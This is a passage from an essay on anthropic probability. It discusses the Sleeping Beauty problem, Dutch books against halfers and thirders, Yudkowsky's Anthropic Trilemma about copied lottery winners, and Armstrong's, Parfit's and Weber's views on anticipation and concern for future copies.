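| **Halfer** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Thirder** | 2/3 | 4/5 |

An evidential thirder, for example, values buying at ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), which is positive below 4/5. She counts the second awakening twice, once in her probability of tails and again in the number of coupons. This leaves her open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she will accept but that will lose her money whatever happens. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet in which she wins 61p if the coin lands heads and pays 60p if it lands tails. She accepts, since the coin is fair. Each time she wakes, she buys a coupon for 75p. In total, she loses 14p if the coin lands heads and 10p if it lands tails.

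Briggs found that causal halfers are open to a similar Dutch book, while causal thirders and evidential halfers are not. This suggests that a person should choose her probability to suit her decision theory. But Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a variant of the problem in which evidential agents lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. Armstrong adds that Dutch books of this kind depend on an assumption about how much Beauty values her other awakenings, which is what differs between the woman who adds and the woman who averages.

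A price of 2/3 therefore fits a causal thirder, an evidential halfer, or someone with no view about which awakening she is in. An observer has even less evidence here than in the case of Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation, where it was clear how many bets he was making.

### Chocolate that nobody remembers

Money from two awakenings adds up in a bank account, but pleasures may not add up in the same way. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi replaces the coupon with chocolate. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. By this definition, her probability of heads is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two options.

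If two pieces are exactly twice as good as one, betting on heads is worth ½. Betting on the random number is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p = 3p/2. The two bets are worth the same when p is 1/3.

Suppose instead that repeating an identical pleasure, which she will then forget, adds nothing. All that matters is whether she has the pleasure at least once. After tails she gets two chances at a low random number, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². She is therefore indifferent when

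½ = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²)

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The only root below 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

Matolcsi's intuition is that the second piece adds something, but less than the first, which puts p between 0.333 and 0.382. If it adds half as much, p is about 0.354. These figures don't look like degrees of belief about a fair coin. The 0.382 also depends on how the random numbers are drawn. If the researchers drew one number and used it for both awakenings, Beauty would get no second chance, and the same attitude to chocolate would give 1/2.

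Matolcsi concludes that in such cases we should ask for the exact bet or decision rather than a probability. This is reasonable advice for someone who has to choose. It shows that this way of measuring Beauty's expectation about the coin also picks up her views on repeated pleasures, but not that she has no expectation.

### A trillion copies of a winner

Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes a case in which copies merge, unlike the awakenings in Sleeping Beauty. An agent that is a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and pauses itself before the draw. If it loses, it resumes. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of it, wakes them for ten seconds so that they can enjoy the news, and then merges them into one.

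Suppose every copy counts as much as the original. Five seconds after waking, a trillion winners, weighted by the one-in-a-billion chance of winning, outweigh the loser by 1,000 to 1, so the agent should apparently be 99.9% confident beforehand that it will see a win. After fifteen seconds there is at most one winner, and the chance of having won seems to be one in a billion again.

Yudkowsky considered several responses, but none satisfied him. One is to accept that the trick works. Anyone with enough computing power could then arrange to experience good luck, although nobody else would notice anything unusual. Bostrom suggested that the agent should expect to find after five seconds that it has won, and after fifteen that it has lost. But an agent that has won after five seconds will certainly still have won ten seconds later, so it can't consider the later win less likely than the earlier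 one without breaking the ordinary rules of probability.

A more radical response is that nobody has a personal future to anticipate. On this view, the present Yudkowsky won't continue as the person who has his memories in five seconds, any more than he will continue as Britney Spears. Yudkowsky doubted that a selfish person could therefore jump off a cliff, confident that somebody else would hit the ground.

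We could also deny that extra copies carry extra weight. The agent might get around this by showing each copy a slightly different scene and making them all forget the difference before they merge. Also, if the number of copies doesn't matter, it is hard to say why we should expect an orderly life rather than a chaotic one in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience.

Yudkowsky noted that quantum branching avoids the problem, because a trillion quantum copies of a winner would together have no more weight than the original winner. But it isn't clear why a similar rule should apply to copies on ordinary computers, since an engineer can add processors.

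### Trading chocolate with a future self

In February 2011, Armstrong proposed a way around such puzzles in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. You ask how many chocolate bars a certain future person would have to receive before you gave up one now, instead of asking whether you should anticipate being that person. If one of two identical copies were about to die, Armstrong would give up a bar so that the survivor could have two, but would not do so for a stranger. Armstrong concluded that subjective anticipation is "encoded in the utility function".

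A week later, Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* applied the test to Yudkowsky's lottery, using a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Armstrong started from the intuitions that a hundred copies having the same pleasant experience are no better than one, and that a copy that doesn't know its situation should use the thirder's probabilities. In each trade, the agent gives up one bar now.

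| When it decides | What it gets in return | Expected gain | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Two bars for each copy if it wins | Almost −1 | No |
| Before the draw | Two bars for the merged agent if it wins | Almost −1 | No |
| After copying, before seeing the result | Two bars for itself if it has won | Almost 1 | Yes |
| After seeing that it has won | Two bars for the merged agent | 1 | Yes |

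By this test, the agent doesn't anticipate winning when asked before the draw, but does anticipate having won while the copies are running. It would pay beforehand to prevent the third trade, which its later selves will want to make. Someone could profit from this reversal, and Armstrong took it as a sign that the intuitions were badly wrong.

One reader thought the reversal might be harmless. Suppose you know that you will briefly and wrongly believe you are about to die, and that someone will then offer you five bars later for one now. It makes sense to give up a second bar to have somebody accept for you. Your values haven't changed, but you will temporarily lack information you have now. Similarly, the copies no longer know which one they are.

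An agent that plans beforehand, as in Armstrong's later theory, doesn't reverse its choice. If it averages over its copies, it would refuse the third trade both before and after the draw. If it adds up their gains, it would accept both times, because a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion copies each gaining a bar is worth a million bars. But the agent can't learn from either plan what it will see when it wakes, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

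### The frequencies that copies would see

Slepnev objected that Armstrong's proposal hides the difficulty in the utility function. That function has to rank whole universes, as in updateless decision theory, whereas the familiar kind ranks a person's own futures. You must therefore decide whether an extra copy of you with a slightly worse piece of chocolate makes a universe better, worse or neither. Slepnev thought this mixed probability and utility into one object that would be harder to discover by introspection. Dai replied that this was no secret, having already pointed it out in an earlier post.

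Slepnev also thought that some of these questions must have definite answers. He argued that if you took part in many experiments that split observers, you would see some outcomes more often than others. He asked whether these frequencies would depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers or on the programs they ran. Another reader replied that an outsider could already say which copies would remember which frequencies. This reader couldn't see what else there was to find out. Nesov added that different copies would remember different things.

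Dai offered an example to show that remembered frequencies may not matter to decisions. In each round, researchers take a man, A, and make two copies of him, B and C. Each of the three guesses whether he is A and then learns the answer. The researchers then make a further copy of each man and give the new copy cake if that man guessed right. Finally, they delete everyone except the original A and start again.

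After a hundred rounds, the survivor remembers being A every time. But if the men always guess "A", one copy eats cake in each round, while if they always guess "not A", two do. Anyone who wants more cake for his copies should therefore guess "not A", even though A is the only result anyone remembers from past rounds.

Slepnev called it cheating to change a frequency by killing observers. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills you as soon as it lands heads, any survivor will remember only tails, but you would surely have been right to expect heads half the time. If we count everyone who learns their label in Dai's example, a third of them are A, which supports the same guess as the cake does. Dai's example is therefore a reason to distrust the survivor's memory, but not a reason to doubt that there is a right frequency to expect. Slepnev admitted that this way of counting might be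 wrong too.

Another reader complained that every decision problem still contains a hidden probability. This is true of the coupon, where Beauty's price depends on the coin. It also limits Armstrong's conclusion, because how much chocolate an agent would give up for a lottery winner depends on the odds of winning as well as on the agent's concern for the winner. The trade therefore can't show that anticipation is purely a matter of utility.

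### Looking forward and caring

The chocolate test also does not reliably distinguish selfish expectation from kindness. Armstrong acknowledged that you might give up chocolate for a copy down the hallway because the copy is a decent person, and suggested using a competitive game in which everyone wants to win. But the problem is not limited to friendly copies. A father might give up far more than chocolate to spare his daughter a painful visit to the dentist, without expecting to feel her pain himself.

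The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "it is only our own experiences to which we can look forward". A father can dread the fact that his daughter will be in pain, but not having her pain himself. Parfit also argued that the special concern we have for our own future doesn't require identity. Suppose a woman splits into two people, each connected to her as she is to her self of yesterday. On the usual view she is identical to neither, but she still has reason to care about both as she would about herself. If anticipation requires identity and concern doesn't, it is puzzling that the two normally go together.

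Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, tries to remove the puzzle by denying that anticipation requires identity. On this account, a person anticipates an experience if she imagines it from the inside, takes it to lie in her future, and assumes that her present stream of consciousness leads to it. If the woman knows that Lefty will wake in a red room and have a flu injection, she can anticipate the injection and, separately, Righty's morning without one. Weber supports this with a test from the philosopher Peter Unger that closely resembles Armstrong's. Even if the woman were completely selfish, she would accept some pain now to spare Lefty much worse pain tomorrow.

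Two of Weber's other examples separate anticipation from reasons for concern. A man convinced that he is Joe Biden hears that Biden will get a flu shot, and anticipates the needle. His concern for Biden makes sense given what he believes, but he has no real reason to care about Biden's future as his own. A woman blind from birth, who will wake tomorrow able to see, can't imagine seeing and so can't anticipate it in Weber's sense, but she still has every reason to care about the woman who will wake.

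The deluded man's case raises a difficulty for Armstrong's conclusion. If he learned who he was, he would stop anticipating the needle because he had corrected a factual mistake, whether or not he cared any less about Biden. Anticipation therefore seems to include a belief about how one is connected to a future person. The blind woman's case is weaker evidence, because she can still expect to see, with 95% confidence, even though she has no mental picture of seeing.

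A factual mistake is harder to find when someone knows everything about the copying. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Dai imagined that you will be tortured in an hour and can make copies of yourself who will escape. Making 99 copies seems to reduce your chance of feeling the torture to one in a hundred, but just as many people suffer as before. If you make the copies, you may expect to escape, or you may care about the average suffering among your future selves. Dai thought that anticipation had evolved in a world without copying and would mislead people in a world with it. Dai eventually gave up looking for probabilities of future experiences that a theory of choice could use.

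### If researchers could run the experiment

Suppose researchers had 1,000 conscious programs and tossed a separate coin for each, leaving one copy after heads and two after tails. Roughly 500 copies would see heads and 1,000 would see tails. Halfers and thirders would both predict these numbers, so counting the copies couldn't support either side.

The copies would remember frequencies, as Slepnev expected. If all of them went on to further rounds, on average they would remember tails in about two thirds of the tosses. If the researchers deleted one copy after each tails, the survivors would remember tails in about half. The result would depend on which copies the researchers kept, and they could calculate it without running the experiment. They also could not discover whether a program running on three processors has three times as much experience as it would on one, a question Yudkowsky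 raised, because all three processors would give the same reports.

Penalizing the copies for inaccurate forecasts wouldn't help either. If each copy's penalty is the square of its error, their best forecast for heads is 1/3 if they want the smallest total penalty, and 1/2 if they want the smallest average within each experiment. The forecast reveals how they combine penalties, just as the coupon revealed how Beauty combined gains.

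The researchers could learn more by changing how much each copy's gains count while keeping the coin the same. They could pay the copies' total winnings into a shared fund in some runs and only the average in others. They could offer Armstrong's coupon in both, and also ask each copy, with nothing at stake, how likely it is that its coin landed tails. If the price the copies would pay moved between 1/2 and 2/3 while their answers stayed the same, the change would reflect what they were trying to achieve and not what they believed. If their answers also changed, it would be much harder to say whether the copies had beliefs about the coin separate from their concern for one another.
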